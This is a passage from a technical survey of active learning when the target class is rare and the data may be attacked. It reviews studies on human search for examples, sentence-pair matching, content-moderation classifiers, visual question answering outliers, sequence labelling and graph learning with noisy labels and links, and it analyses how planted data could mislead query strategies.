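DIRECT resisted 20% label noise, but Nuggehalli and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, so most of them fell on common images. An annotator who wanted to erase the rare class from the example would have to mislabel only 100 images, or 1% of the pool. The result is therefore no evidence that DIRECT would resist a dishonest annotator.

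Choosing each query from a random sample avoids some planted images but also misses rare ones. Suppose an attacker plants 50 images at the top of the ranking in a pool of 10,000. A learner that searches the whole pool will query them first. A learner using Ertekin and colleagues' shortcut draws 59 random images before each query. Its sample includes a planted image only about 26% of the time, but it includes a rare one only 45% of the time. Limiting how many of each contributor's images the learner queries would avoid this trade-off, provided the team knows where each image came from and the attacker cannot pose as many contributors.

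## Finding examples so rare that random labels miss them

GALAXY and similar methods need a labelled example of the rare class before they can look for more, and random sampling may not supply one. If one item in 10,000 is positive, meaning that it belongs to the class a team is looking for, the chance that 1,000 random labels include no positives is

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 0.905.$$

The team would have to label about 30,000 randomly chosen items for a 95% chance of finding one example of the rare class. Until then, uncertainty sampling has almost no information to guide its choices. A classifier trained only on negatives minimises its loss by predicting negative for every item. Its probabilities may still vary a little between items, but the variation cannot reflect resemblance to a class that is absent from its training data.

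A version of the threshold problem from the theory section shows how much one positive example helps. Suppose the positives fill a single interval between 0 and 1 that covers a ten-thousandth of that range. A negative label doesn't tell the learner which side the interval is on, so binary search cannot start, and the learner may need about 10,000 labels to hit the interval. Once somebody supplies one positive, binary search can locate both ends to within 0.000005 with 36 labels. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) proves that letting the learner ask a person to search a database can reduce the number of queries exponentially on some problems.

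### Paying people to search

Attenberg and Provost compared searching with labelling in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), later published as *Why label when you can search?* (2010). They were working for AdSafe Media, which rated web pages so that brands could keep their advertisements away from pornography or hate speech. Between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million was objectionable, depending on the category.

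Attenberg and Provost use the term "guided learning" for having people find examples of each class with search engines and their own knowledge. They tested it on six text collections with between 20 and 200 negatives per positive, measuring the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative. Guided learning improved the AUC much faster than uncertainty sampling did, and also faster than a committee method designed for skewed classes. When they raised the skew to 10,000 to one on web pages about science, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find any positives with 10,000 labels.

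Searching for an example may cost more than labelling one, so the experiments varied the price of a searched example from half the price of a label to 16 times that price. On a collection of newsgroup posts with about 80 negatives per positive, guided learning and uncertainty sampling did equally well for the same money when a searched example cost about eight times as much as a label. In practice, outsourced workers had found several hundred positive pages, each for about twice the price of labelling a page. Search can be cheap because it is often easier to think of an example of hate speech and find it than to read a borderline page carefully.

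Half of the examples in this comparison were negatives, which a team hardly needs to search for. Attenberg and Provost suggest labelling random pages as negative without looking at them, which would halve the cost. If one page in 10,000 is positive, a set of 1,000 random pages has only about a 10% chance of containing a mislabelled positive.

Search also helped find positives that uncertainty sampling was slow to reach. On the newsgroup posts, uncertainty sampling improved quickly, stalled, and then improved again. Attenberg and Provost tracked where the model ranked each positive and found whole groups that it confidently classified as negative, which the learner did not query until it had used up the less certain examples. A person who thinks of the missing kind of post can find it at once. When each search counted as eight labels, a mixed strategy that began with search and switched to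 uncertainty sampling when the gains slowed did better than either alone.

In these experiments, however, Attenberg and Provost only simulated a searcher, by drawing at random from the known positives and negatives. Real searchers find what a search engine ranks highly and what they already have in mind, so they may miss the same unusual groups that the model misses. Later examples may also be harder to find than the first few hundred.

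### Matching sentences when almost no pair matches

Tasks that compare every possible pair of items can be extremely skewed. A forum that wants to merge duplicate questions, for example, has to check every pair of questions, and almost none match. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, studied questions from the website Quora, where about one test pair in 200,000 was a duplicate. In WikiQA, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, about one in 57,000 was a match.

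The standard Quora data set is far more balanced, with duplicates making up roughly half of the training pairs. Its makers chose the non-duplicates partly by looking for questions on similar topics. The best of four standard language models classified 84.4% of pairs correctly on test data of this kind, but none of the four had an average precision above 2.4% on all possible pairs. Precision is the share of predicted duplicates that are real, and average precision averages it over the whole ranking as the model finds more of the duplicates.

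A small error rate matters a lot when matches are this rare. Suppose a model finds 80% of duplicates and wrongly accepts 0.1% of the other pairs. Among 200,000 pairs, it would find 0.8 duplicates on average and wrongly accept about 200 other pairs, a precision of 0.4%. The models also did worse on unrelated pairs than one might expect. One matched a question about seasonal affective disorder with one about puberty with high confidence, presumably because its training data contained so few unrelated pairs.

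Active learning could supply better pairs, but the training questions form 38 billion of them, far too many to score one by one in every round. Mussmann and colleagues therefore used a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, an embedding $e(x)$, and compares only the embeddings:

$$P(\text{match})=\sigma\big(w\cos(e(x_1),e(x_2))+b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are learned, with $w$ positive. The most probable matches are therefore the pairs with the closest embeddings, which standard software can find quickly. The 38 billion pairs come from only about 276,000 questions. Looking up the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each question leaves at most 276 million pairs, or 0.7% of the total. The uncertain pairs are among these, because the model is confident that nearly all the others don't match.

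The embeddings also solved the cold-start problem. The learner first queried the 2,048 pairs that a pretrained network placed closest together, then retrained and queried a larger batch in each round. The labels came from the existing data sets, and Mussmann and colleagues counted a pair as negative unless these labels implied it was a match.

| Choice of training pairs | Quora matches found | Quora average precision | WikiQA matches found | WikiQA average precision |
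|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 2.8% | 1 | 1.3% |
| Closest under the pretrained network | 16,422 | 25.1% | 169 | 8.2% |
| Most probable matches, updated each round | 103,181 | 32.4% | 757 | 15.1% |
| Most uncertain pairs, updated each round | 87,594 | 32.5% | 742 | 20.1% |
| Original data set | 124,625 | 15.4% | 1,040 | 2.2% |

The first four rows use 232,100 labels for Quora and 16,640 for WikiQA, and the original data sets are slightly larger. Uncertainty sampling found 70% of the Quora matches by labelling six of every million pairs, an enrichment factor of about 115,000. With 16,640 labels, it did slightly better than the pretrained network's choices did with 232,100.

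Every row of the table uses the embedding model. On the Quora data, choosing better pairs roughly doubled that model's average precision, from 15.4% on the original data to 32.5%. Mussmann and colleagues compare the 32.5% with the standard models' 2.4%, which overstates the effect of active learning because it also includes the effect of changing the model. On WikiQA, nearly all of the improvement came from the choice of pairs.

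Finding matches accounted for only part of uncertainty sampling's benefit. When Mussmann and colleagues trained the model on every Quora match and an equal number of random non-matches, average precision was 22.2%, ten points lower than with uncertainty sampling. Attenberg and Provost had simulated essentially the same way of drawing from each class, and in their tests it beat uncertainty sampling. Mussmann and colleagues attribute that earlier result mainly to the difficulty of finding a useful starting set. Human search therefore seems most valuable when no pretrained network can gather the first positives.

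### Searching only near what is already labelled

In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) used a similar idea in their method, SEALS, to search collections of up to 10 billion images.

1. The learner starts with five positive images and 95 random negatives. A pretrained network has already computed features for the whole pool.
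2. It looks up the nearest neighbours of every labelled image, usually 100 each. Only these neighbours are candidates for labelling.
3. It trains a simple classifier on the features and queries the best 100 candidates, for example those with the highest entropy.
4. It adds the neighbours of the newly labelled images to the candidates and returns to step 3.

SEALS needs about as many labels as a full search but less computation. On 450 ImageNet classes, each making up 0.11% to 0.20% of the pool, entropy sampling with 2,000 labels reached a mean average precision of 0.695 whether it searched the whole pool or only the neighbours, as SEALS does. Random sampling reached 0.436. SEALS searched less than 7% of the pool. On the 10 billion images, it chose each batch in seconds on one machine, whereas a full search took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores.

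The method doesn't help find the five starting positives. It also spreads only from one image to its neighbours, so it can miss a positive that no chain of neighbours connects to the starting set. Coleman and colleagues found that it worked better for concepts whose images formed large connected groups with short paths between images. It did much better on "monster truck" and "blackberry" than on "electric blue" and "meal", whose images were scattered. A blue car and a blue dress may have little in common besides their colour, so a network trained to recognise objects will probably place them far apart.

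Longer neighbour lists help with scattered concepts. On OpenImages, which has 6.8 million images, SEALS reached 0.386 with 100 neighbours and 0.395 with 1,000, compared with 0.399 for a search of the whole pool. A team could also start from several different kinds of positives, which would take a few more human searches but hardly any more labels.

Coleman and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit the neighbour lists. Someone who knew the five starting positives could plant 100 near-copies of each. These 500 images would replace all the real neighbours in the five lists, so the learner would have to reach other positives through different labelled images.

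### Rare violations in content moderation

Companies that moderate content face this problem every day. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier to detect text such as threats and sexual content. The results are OpenAI's own and rest partly on private traffic. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats.

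For categories with few public examples, OpenAI started with artificial ones. The team asked GPT-3, a language model, to write posts about self-harm with randomly varied narrators, settings and writing styles, and used these to train the first classifier and the annotators. Later, when the team had many good labels, adding a lot of unchecked artificial text made the classifier worse.

In each round, the current classifier scored a large random sample of traffic, and three rules selected texts to label. The first drew at random, the second drew from texts that scored above a threshold for some category, and the third took texts with scores near 0.5. Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with purely random selection over three rounds of about 2,000 labels, starting from 6,000 labelled public examples. The table gives the share of selected texts that fell into each of several categories.

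| Category | Random selection | Active selection | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Any undesired category | 3.4% | About 40% | About 12 |

The classifier trained on the actively selected texts also improved more in every category. Markov and colleagues call active learning "a necessity", and the results for the common categories support this. The highest ratio, 22, is much less certain. If the percentages cover all three rounds, 0.03% of 6,000 texts is about two hateful threats, compared with about 40 under active selection. One threat more or fewer in the random sample would have changed the ratio to about 13 or 40. The experiment tested the three rules only in combination, so it cannot show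 how much uncertainty sampling contributed.

### A few hundred expert labels at Google

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method Google uses to find advertisements that break its policies. The results are again a company's own, published on its research blog. The method starts with a written definition instead of labelled examples.

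1. A large language model reads a description of, say, clickbait and labels a large set of advertisements as clickbait or benign.
2. The system clusters the two groups separately and looks for clusters that overlap.
3. Within each overlap, it finds pairs of very similar advertisements that the model labelled differently. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the data.
4. Experts label these pairs. One random part of their labels goes into training the model, and the other into testing it.
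5. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Two annotators who each call a random 5% of advertisements clickbait agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa is zero.

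One study compared models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with models trained on about 400 expert labels for an easier task and 250 for a harder one. Testing used about 250 more expert labels for the easier task and 150 more for the harder one.

| Model size | Task | Kappa, crowdsourced labels | Kappa, expert labels | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
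| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

Matching or beating 100,000 crowd labels with a few hundred expert labels is impressive, but the experiments don't show why it worked, because the two sets differ both in which advertisements they contain and in who labelled them. The crowd's labels agreed only moderately with the experts' (kappas of 0.59 and 0.41), so better labels may explain much of the gain. Having experts label random advertisements would have separated the two effects. These experiments reduced the number of labels by a factor of about 250 to 400. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

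The same process chose all the test advertisements and the expert training set, which gives the models trained on that set an advantage. About 40% of the chosen advertisements were positive, although fewer than 1% of advertisements in Google's traffic are clickbait. The kappas therefore measure performance on confusing cases. They do not measure how many false alarms the model would raise on ordinary advertisements, or how many violations it confidently labels benign.

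### Measuring how common violations are

About 40% of OpenAI's actively selected texts were undesirable, compared with 3.4% of the random sample, so counting violations in the selected texts would overstate how common they are in traffic. Importance weights cannot correct the count if some items had no chance of selection, as is the case with most query strategies. The simplest remedy is to label a separate random sample and keep it out of training, so that it can also test the model fairly. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* also reports that, in a simulated labelling tool, improving a classifier conflicted with getting unbiased estimates of its performance.

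Random sampling requires many labels when positives are rare. If 1,000 random labels contain no violations, a team can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. It would need about 96,000 labels to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value. OpenAI's validation set held about 5,500 texts from its traffic. If OpenAI drew them at random, the set would have contained only one or two hateful threats, too few to measure how well the classifier detects them.

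Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, reduces this cost. They want to know what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. Each day they draw a random sample in which widely seen and risky-looking items have a higher chance of selection, but every item has some chance. If item $i$ had $C_i$ views and a probability $p_i$ of being drawn, and $Y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, their estimate is

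$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i}.$$

Dividing by $p_i$ is the same weighting as in importance-weighted active learning, so the risk scores affect the precision of the estimate without biasing it.

This works well only if the risk scores find most of the violations. Suppose 100 of a million equally viewed items are violations, and the 1,000 riskiest items include 80 of them. A team that labels 500 of the risky items and 500 of the rest will find about 40 violations among the risky items and estimate that there are 80 in that group. It has only a 1% chance of finding any of the other 20. If it finds one, that item will count as 1,998 violations and push the total estimate above 2,000. The estimate is therefore right on average, but it is usually about 80, which is too low.

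Pinterest now has a language model label the sample, which Dobi and colleagues say costs less than a tenth as much as human review. However, its false alarms can swamp rare violations, as wrong labels did in the skewed image pools. If the labeller detects a share $r$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable items, the measured rate is

$$\theta_L=r\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

With a true rate of 0.1%, $r=0.9$ and $f=0.1\%$, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost double. Dobi and colleagues can correct for this by computing $(\theta_L-f)/(r-f)$, but they need human labels to estimate $f$. If people checked 10,000 acceptable items, the labeller would have wrongly flagged about 10 of them, but by chance it could easily have flagged 4 or 16. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.17%.

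## Sequences, graphs and questions about images

Query strategies usually assume that an example is a single item with a single label, and that the model will learn something from that label. Structured data can break these assumptions. A question about an image may need a skill the model doesn't have, a sentence may need a label for every word, and the label of one page in a network also affects the model's predictions for the pages linked to it.

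### Questions that a model cannot learn to answer

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image by choosing from a fixed list of answers. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether active learning reduces the number of labels this task needs. It compared random sampling with seven active learning strategies: least confidence, entropy, two methods that run the network several times with random parts switched off, and three versions of core-set selection, based on the image, the question or both. The five models tested ranged from logistic regression to LXMERT, a large network pretrained on images and text.

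| Data set | Questions in pool | Possible answers | Active learning compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Sports | 5,000 | 20 | Least confidence slightly better with one model, otherwise level or worse |
| VQA-Food | 4,000 | 20 | Similar to VQA-Sports |
| VQA-2 | 400,000 | 3,130 | No better |
| GQA | 900,000 | 1,842 | Level or slightly worse |

Karamcheti and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations, since the result held in every test. They varied the starting set from 5% to 50% of the pool, in case the first model was too weak to choose well. They included core-set selection in case the batches were redundant. They also built the two small data sets in case the number of answers was the problem, since some answers in VQA-2 appear only nine times and a random tenth of the data would miss such an answer 39% of the time.

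To find the cause, they trained a model on the whole labelled pool and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer after each pass through the data. For 25% to 30% of the questions, this probability was low on average and hardly varied, meaning the model never learned to answer them.

These questions fell into recognisable groups. In VQA-2, answering them required reading text in the image or knowing something the image doesn't show, such as the meaning of a symbol. In GQA, some were ambiguous, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several objects, and others needed several steps of reasoning. Karamcheti and colleagues checked a random sample of 100, and each question belonged to one of these groups. They call such questions collective outliers because each looks ordinary by itself but the group differs from the rest of the data.

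Labels do not make the model any surer about these questions, so uncertainty sampling keeps choosing them. Müller and Böttinger's planted images had the same effect on a learner, but here the outliers were part of the original data. Core-set selection also chooses them, because the model never learns features that would bring them closer to the labelled questions. Each batch was 10% of the pool, so there were enough outliers to fill two or three batches. The strategies queried many of the hardest questions early and moved on to easier ones only as the hard ones ran out.

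Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the questions for which the average probability multiplied by its variation was lowest. When they removed half of the pool, the best active learning strategies needed a half to a third as many labels as random sampling. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25% of the pool, and smaller still at 10%.

This is good evidence that the contents of the pool caused the failure, but the method can't yet be used as a defence, because the ranking requires the answer to every question in the pool. Outliers made up at most 30% of the pool, so the removed half must have included other questions too. Some of these were probably questions that the model always answers correctly, since they vary very little.

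They suggest training a separate classifier to recognise unlearnable questions as labels come in, but did not test this. The learner would have to request labels for some outliers before the classifier could recognise them. A team could instead write a simple rule, such as skipping every question that asks what a sign says. This would require no labels, but it only makes sense if the model can't read and its users don't need it to.

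### Why summed uncertainty favours long sentences

Some tasks need a label for every word. To find names in "Maria Lopez moved to Lisbon", an annotator marks the first two words as a person, the last as a place and the other two as "none". The learner usually queries whole sentences, so it has to combine the uncertainty about each word into one score. Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, compared the total with the average. If a sentence has $T$ words and $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for word $t$, the two scores are

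$$\text{total}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{average}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t.$$

| Sentence | Words | Entropy per word | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 30 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Short | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A learner that ranks sentences by total uncertainty queries the long sentence, because every extra word adds to the total, even if the model has almost no uncertainty about that word. If it used the average per word, it would query the short one.

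The total can therefore be higher for the sentence in which the model makes fewer mistakes. With two possible labels per word, an entropy of 0.1 means the model gives the more likely label a probability of about 98%, and 0.5 means about 80%. If these probabilities are accurate, the model will get 0.6 words wrong on average in the long sentence and 1.0 in the short one. Least confidence would query the short sentence because, if the words are independent, its most likely labelling has a probability of $0.8^5=0.33$, compared with $0.98^{30}=0.55$ for the long one.

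The average has a different problem. Most words in ordinary text are not part of a name, so "none" is by far the most common label, and a model soon becomes sure of it. Suppose a 30-word sentence contains a two-word name with an entropy of 0.6 per word, and the other 28 words have 0.01 each. The total is 1.48, but the average is only 0.05. A three-word sentence with no names and an entropy of 0.1 per word has a higher average, so the learner would query it instead and learn nothing about names.

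Settles and Craven tested 15 query strategies on eight text collections, starting from five labelled examples and making up to 150 queries. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of predicted names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds. The table gives the area under the curve of F1 against the number of queries. The maximum possible area is 150.

| Query rule | News articles (CoNLL-03) | Mean of eight collections |
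|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Longest first | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| Average entropy per word | 38.9 | 78.0 |
| Total entropy of the words | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| Least confidence | 89.4 | 91.6 |
| Information density | 89.6 | 92.2 |

Averaging did worse than random sampling on four of the eight collections. Settles and Craven examined the queries and found that rules that divide by length sometimes chose short sentences with few or no names. Querying the longest sentences first was hardly better than random sampling, so length alone does not explain why the total did well.

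However, these results count a long sentence and a short one as one query each. If annotators charge by the word, 150 sentences of 30 words cost six times as much as 150 sentences of five words. A fairer score would divide the total entropy by the cost of labelling the sentence. Suppose this cost is one unit per word plus a fixed cost of $a$ units per sentence. In the first example, the long sentence is the better purchase only if

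$$\frac{3.0}{a+30}>\frac{2.5}{a+5},\qquad\text{or}\qquad a>120.$$

The short sentence is therefore almost always better there. In the example with the name, the 30-word sentence is better once $a$ exceeds about four. Dividing by cost avoids both mistakes, but the team has to know the cost. Settles and Craven say that annotation time does not depend on length in any simple way, so a team would do better to time its own annotators than to assume a price per word.

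A summed score could also help an attacker, although they did not test this. A long planted document would rank highly even if the model were only slightly unsure about each word, so the attacker wouldn't need access to the model. The document would also cost more to label.

Information density, the best rule on average, multiplies the entropy of the whole labelling by the sentence's average similarity to the rest of the pool. This steers the learner away from isolated outliers and requires no extra labels, because the similarities depend only on the unlabelled text. It would probably help less against collective outliers, which resemble one another and can make up a quarter of the pool, or against an attacker who plants many near-copies.

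### How a label spreads through a graph

A graph consists of items, called nodes, and the links between them. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, the links are citations, and each paper's label is its topic. Graph neural networks combine each node's features with those of its neighbours. A simpler method, label propagation, passes labels along the links. Both assume that linked nodes usually belong to the same class.

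Learners sometimes query whole graphs, and must again combine many scores into one. *ALINC* (Plettenberg, Huseljic and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which an annotator has to analyse an entire graph to label one node, and can then label the other nodes with little extra work. It tested ten strategies with three ways of combining node scores, and found that core-set selection, BADGE and a clustering method called TypiClust worked best. More often, the learner queries single nodes in one large graph.

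How far a label spreads depends on the labelled node's position in the graph. One way to measure this is with a random walk that starts at node $j$ and, at each step, chooses uniformly between staying at the current node and moving to any one of its neighbours. The influence of a labelled node $i$ on node $j$ is the probability that the walk is at $i$ after $k$ steps.

Suppose a central paper has links to four outer papers, which have no other links. After two steps, the influences are:

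| Labelled paper | Influence on itself | Influence on the central paper | Influence on each other outer paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.44 | – | 0.35 |
| One outer paper | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The central paper is the better query because its label affects the predictions for all the others, but a mistake there also does the most harm. If the annotator gives it the wrong topic and nobody labels the others, the model will probably get all five papers wrong. A wrong label on an outer paper does less harm because a correct label on the central paper has 3.5 times as much influence on the remaining papers.

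False links cause errors even when every label is correct. Suppose this group is about biology, a second group of the same shape is about physics, and the learner has labelled both central papers correctly. A false link from an outer biology paper to the central physics paper gives the biology paper one labelled neighbour from each topic, so label propagation gives it a 50% probability of being physics. A second false link, from the same biology paper to an outer physics paper, raises that probability to 60%, and the biology paper is misclassified. The second link also lowers the outer physics paper's probability of being physics from 100% to 80%.

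### Weighing influence against reliability

In *RIM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one that designed GALAXY, looked for nodes whose labels are influential and likely to be correct. They first trained models on random sets of 20 labels from Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers. With correct labels, accuracy tended to rise with the influence of the labelled nodes. When half of the labels were wrong, greater influence could lower accuracy.

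Their method, RIM, estimates how reliable a label is by comparing it with earlier ones. Suppose annotators are right with probability $\alpha$, there are $c$ classes, and a new label matches that of an earlier node. If the two nodes have a similarity of $s$ after their features have spread along the links, the new label's reliability is

$$r=\frac{\alpha s}{\alpha s+(1-\alpha)\dfrac{1-s}{c-1}}.$$

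With seven classes and annotators who are right 70% of the time, a similarity of 0.5 raises the reliability to 0.93, and a similarity of 0.05 lowers it to 0.42. If several earlier nodes share the label, RIM averages the estimates based on them and gives more weight to the more reliable nodes.

1. It multiplies each labelled node's influence by its reliability. A node counts as reached if the largest of these products exceeds a threshold.
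2. It adds the node that would increase the number of reached nodes the most, assuming a reliability of $\alpha$ for the new label, and repeats this until the batch is full.
3. It gets the labels and updates the reliabilities.
4. When it trains the model, it weights each label by its reliability.

With a threshold of 0.2, a fully reliable label on the central paper reaches all five papers in the example. If the label's reliability is 0.5, its influence on the outer papers drops from 0.35 to 0.175, which is below the threshold, so the label reaches only the central paper.

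The table gives test accuracy for graph neural networks trained on 20 labels per class, 30% of them wrong. The GPA strategy learns how to query by trial and error on other graphs, and Zhang and colleagues added a correction for label noise to it.

| Strategy | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.6% | 56.3% | 63.3% | 75.2% |
| GPA with noise correction | 72.8% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 77.9% |
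| RIM without reliability | 73.4% | 61.9% | 68.9% | – |
| RIM | 77.9% | 67.5% | 73.2% | 80.1% |

On Cora, choosing influential nodes accounts for 7.8 points of RIM's lead over random sampling, and the reliability estimates add another 4.5. The random baseline seems to have had no noise correction, so the comparison with GPA is fairer. RIM needs no extra labels to protect against noise. Asking three annotators about every node instead would triple the number of labels to pay for and raise label accuracy from 70% to about 84%, assuming the annotators make independent mistakes and ties are broken at random.

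RIM was not built to resist an attacker. Zhang and colleagues introduced wrong labels at random and gave the method the expected error rate. The formula also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the other classes. A dishonest annotator could give the same wrong label to several similar nodes, which would make each of those labels look more reliable. The first label from a rare class can look unreliable even when it is correct, because there is no earlier label for it to match.

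### False links harm the model more than the choice

False links can mislead both the query strategy and the model that later uses the graph. Chi, Qi and colleagues (2024) separated these two effects in *Active Learning for Graphs with Noisy Structures*. They doubled the number of links in three citation networks by adding false ones between papers of different classes. The first four rows of the table are for AGE, a strategy that combines uncertainty with a node's position and typicality.

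| Where the false links were | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 77.1% | 68.3% | 76.5% |
| Only in the graph used to choose nodes | 76.1% | 67.2% | 73.6% |
| In both graphs | 52.7% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| In both, after simple cleaning | 57.5% | 51.6% | 57.0% |
| In both, with GALClean+ instead of AGE | 70.4% | 67.7% | 75.8% |

Across the four strategies tested, attacks that affected only the choice of nodes reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 5.5 points, while attacks that also affected the model reduced it by 20 to 28 points. Random sampling would therefore be poor protection, because the model would still use the links even though random sampling ignores them when choosing nodes.

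GALClean+, the team's own method, alternates between choosing nodes and cleaning the graph. It groups the nodes into clusters and queries one from each, preferring nodes that are typical of their cluster and similar to their neighbours. It then predicts a class for every node, treats links between nodes of different predicted classes as suspect, and trains a second model to give those links less weight. This takes computing time but no extra labels.

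The measure of how well a node resembles its neighbours has the same weakness as total entropy. Chi and colleagues define it as a sum of similarities, so 30 neighbours with a similarity of 0.1 score higher than five with 0.5. If the features are word counts, no similarity is negative, so false links added by an attacker can never lower a node's score. Averaging the similarities would be harder to exploit.

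They also tested an attack that adds up to 20% more links, chosen to do as much damage as possible. GALClean+ still outperformed the other strategies, but the attack does not appear to have been designed with GALClean+'s cleaning step in mind.

### Rare classes in a graph

Links in a graph can make a rare class harder to learn. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) explains that nodes influence their neighbours through the neural network's layers, which leaves small classes even less well represented. The positions of the labelled nodes in the graph also matter.

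Yu, Zhu and Li (2024), in *Class-Balanced and Reinforced Active Learning on Graphs*, trained a query strategy, GCBR, by trial and error. The strategy receives one reward when a query improves the model and another when it finds a class with few labels, much as in TAILOR. A second version, GCBR++, subtracts a small penalty if the class already has its equal share of the label budget. The table shows results for a network of 34,493 physics authors in five classes, with 100 labels. The network's own imbalance ratio is 0.15. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes.

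| Strategy | Imbalance ratio of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 82.8 |
| ALLIE | 0.01 | 71.7 |
| GPA | 0.06 | 86.2 |
| AGE | 0.50 | 88.1 |
| GCBR | 0.61 | 90.5 |
| GCBR++ | 0.81 | 90.3 |

ALLIE's result is surprising because the method was designed for skewed graphs. Its code was not available, and Yu and colleagues rebuilt only the part that selects nodes, which may have put it at a disadvantage. AGE does not take classes into account, yet it came within about two points of GCBR. Balance is useful only up to a point, since the most balanced labels did not give the best model on any of the five networks in the comparison.

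GCBR learned its strategy on Cora, where every label was known, then applied it unchanged to the other networks. A team can train on a public graph in the same way, so this step doesn't require it to label more of its own data. But the experiments also set aside 500 nodes for validation, five times the number of labels acquired on the physics network.

### What the work of 2025 and 2026 leaves out

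The closest recent work on attacked graphs is theoretical. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who adds fake nodes, such as fake accounts in a social network, and links them to one another at will. Linking them to genuine nodes is harder, so these links may touch at most $b$ genuine nodes. The learner can query a node to find out whether it is fake.

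Bressan and colleagues prove that if fake nodes are a sizeable share of the graph, the learner can find all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, with a similar number of false alarms, using about $b/\varepsilon$ queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With $b=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner needs on the order of 500 queries, however many fake nodes there are. If the attacker reaches twice as many genuine accounts, the defender needs twice as many labels.

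The theorem requires the genuine part of the graph to be well connected, so that the fake nodes stand out as a large group with few contacts outside it. If the learner may misclassify 10% of all nodes, this means $b$ must be less than about a millionth of the number of contacts that any large genuine group has with the rest. Unless the unspecified constant is large, no attack on a network of a million accounts meets this condition. The result explains what makes an attack take many labels to detect, but a team could not use it to set a label budget.

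Other recent studies cover only part of the problem:

- *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) trains a detector to find labels that don't fit a node's neighbours. It deals with an attacker who changes existing training labels, and leaves open how to choose nodes for labelling.
- *GATTA* (2026) is an active learning method, but its experiments start with one labelled node from every class and report ordinary accuracy. They therefore skip the search for a rare class.
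- *Active Few-Shot Learning for Vertex Classification Starting from an Unlabeled Dataset* (2025) comes closer to a realistic start, with one experiment in which the learner has to estimate the number of classes.
- *Beyond Sparse Supervision* (2026) studies fraud detection with labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the nodes. It leaves smaller budgets out of its main comparison because they might include very few fraudulent nodes, which is the case where a good query strategy would help most.

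As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested a query strategy on a graph that is both under attack and short of examples from one class. There also seems to be no attack designed to make a graph learner query planted nodes, in the way that Zhi and colleagues' attack makes an image learner query planted images.

The combination is realistic, because in fraud detection the rare class consists of attackers who choose their own links. Suppose fraudsters link their accounts mostly to honest ones, so that a new fraudulent account has a similarity of only 0.1 to the one labelled fraud case. With two classes and annotators who are right 90% of the time, RIM's formula gives a correct "fraud" label a reliability of $0.09/(0.09+0.09)=0.5$. RIM's check for wrong labels would halve the weight of one of the learner's few correct labels for the rare class.

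## Malware detection, where attackers, rare classes and drift meet

Malware detectors face three problems at once: criminals write some of the programs in the pool, malicious programs are usually a small minority, and both malicious and ordinary programs keep changing. Researchers call change over time in a deployed model's data concept drift. Because of drift, active learning has to continue for as long as the detector is in use, since the detector soon becomes outdated without new labels.

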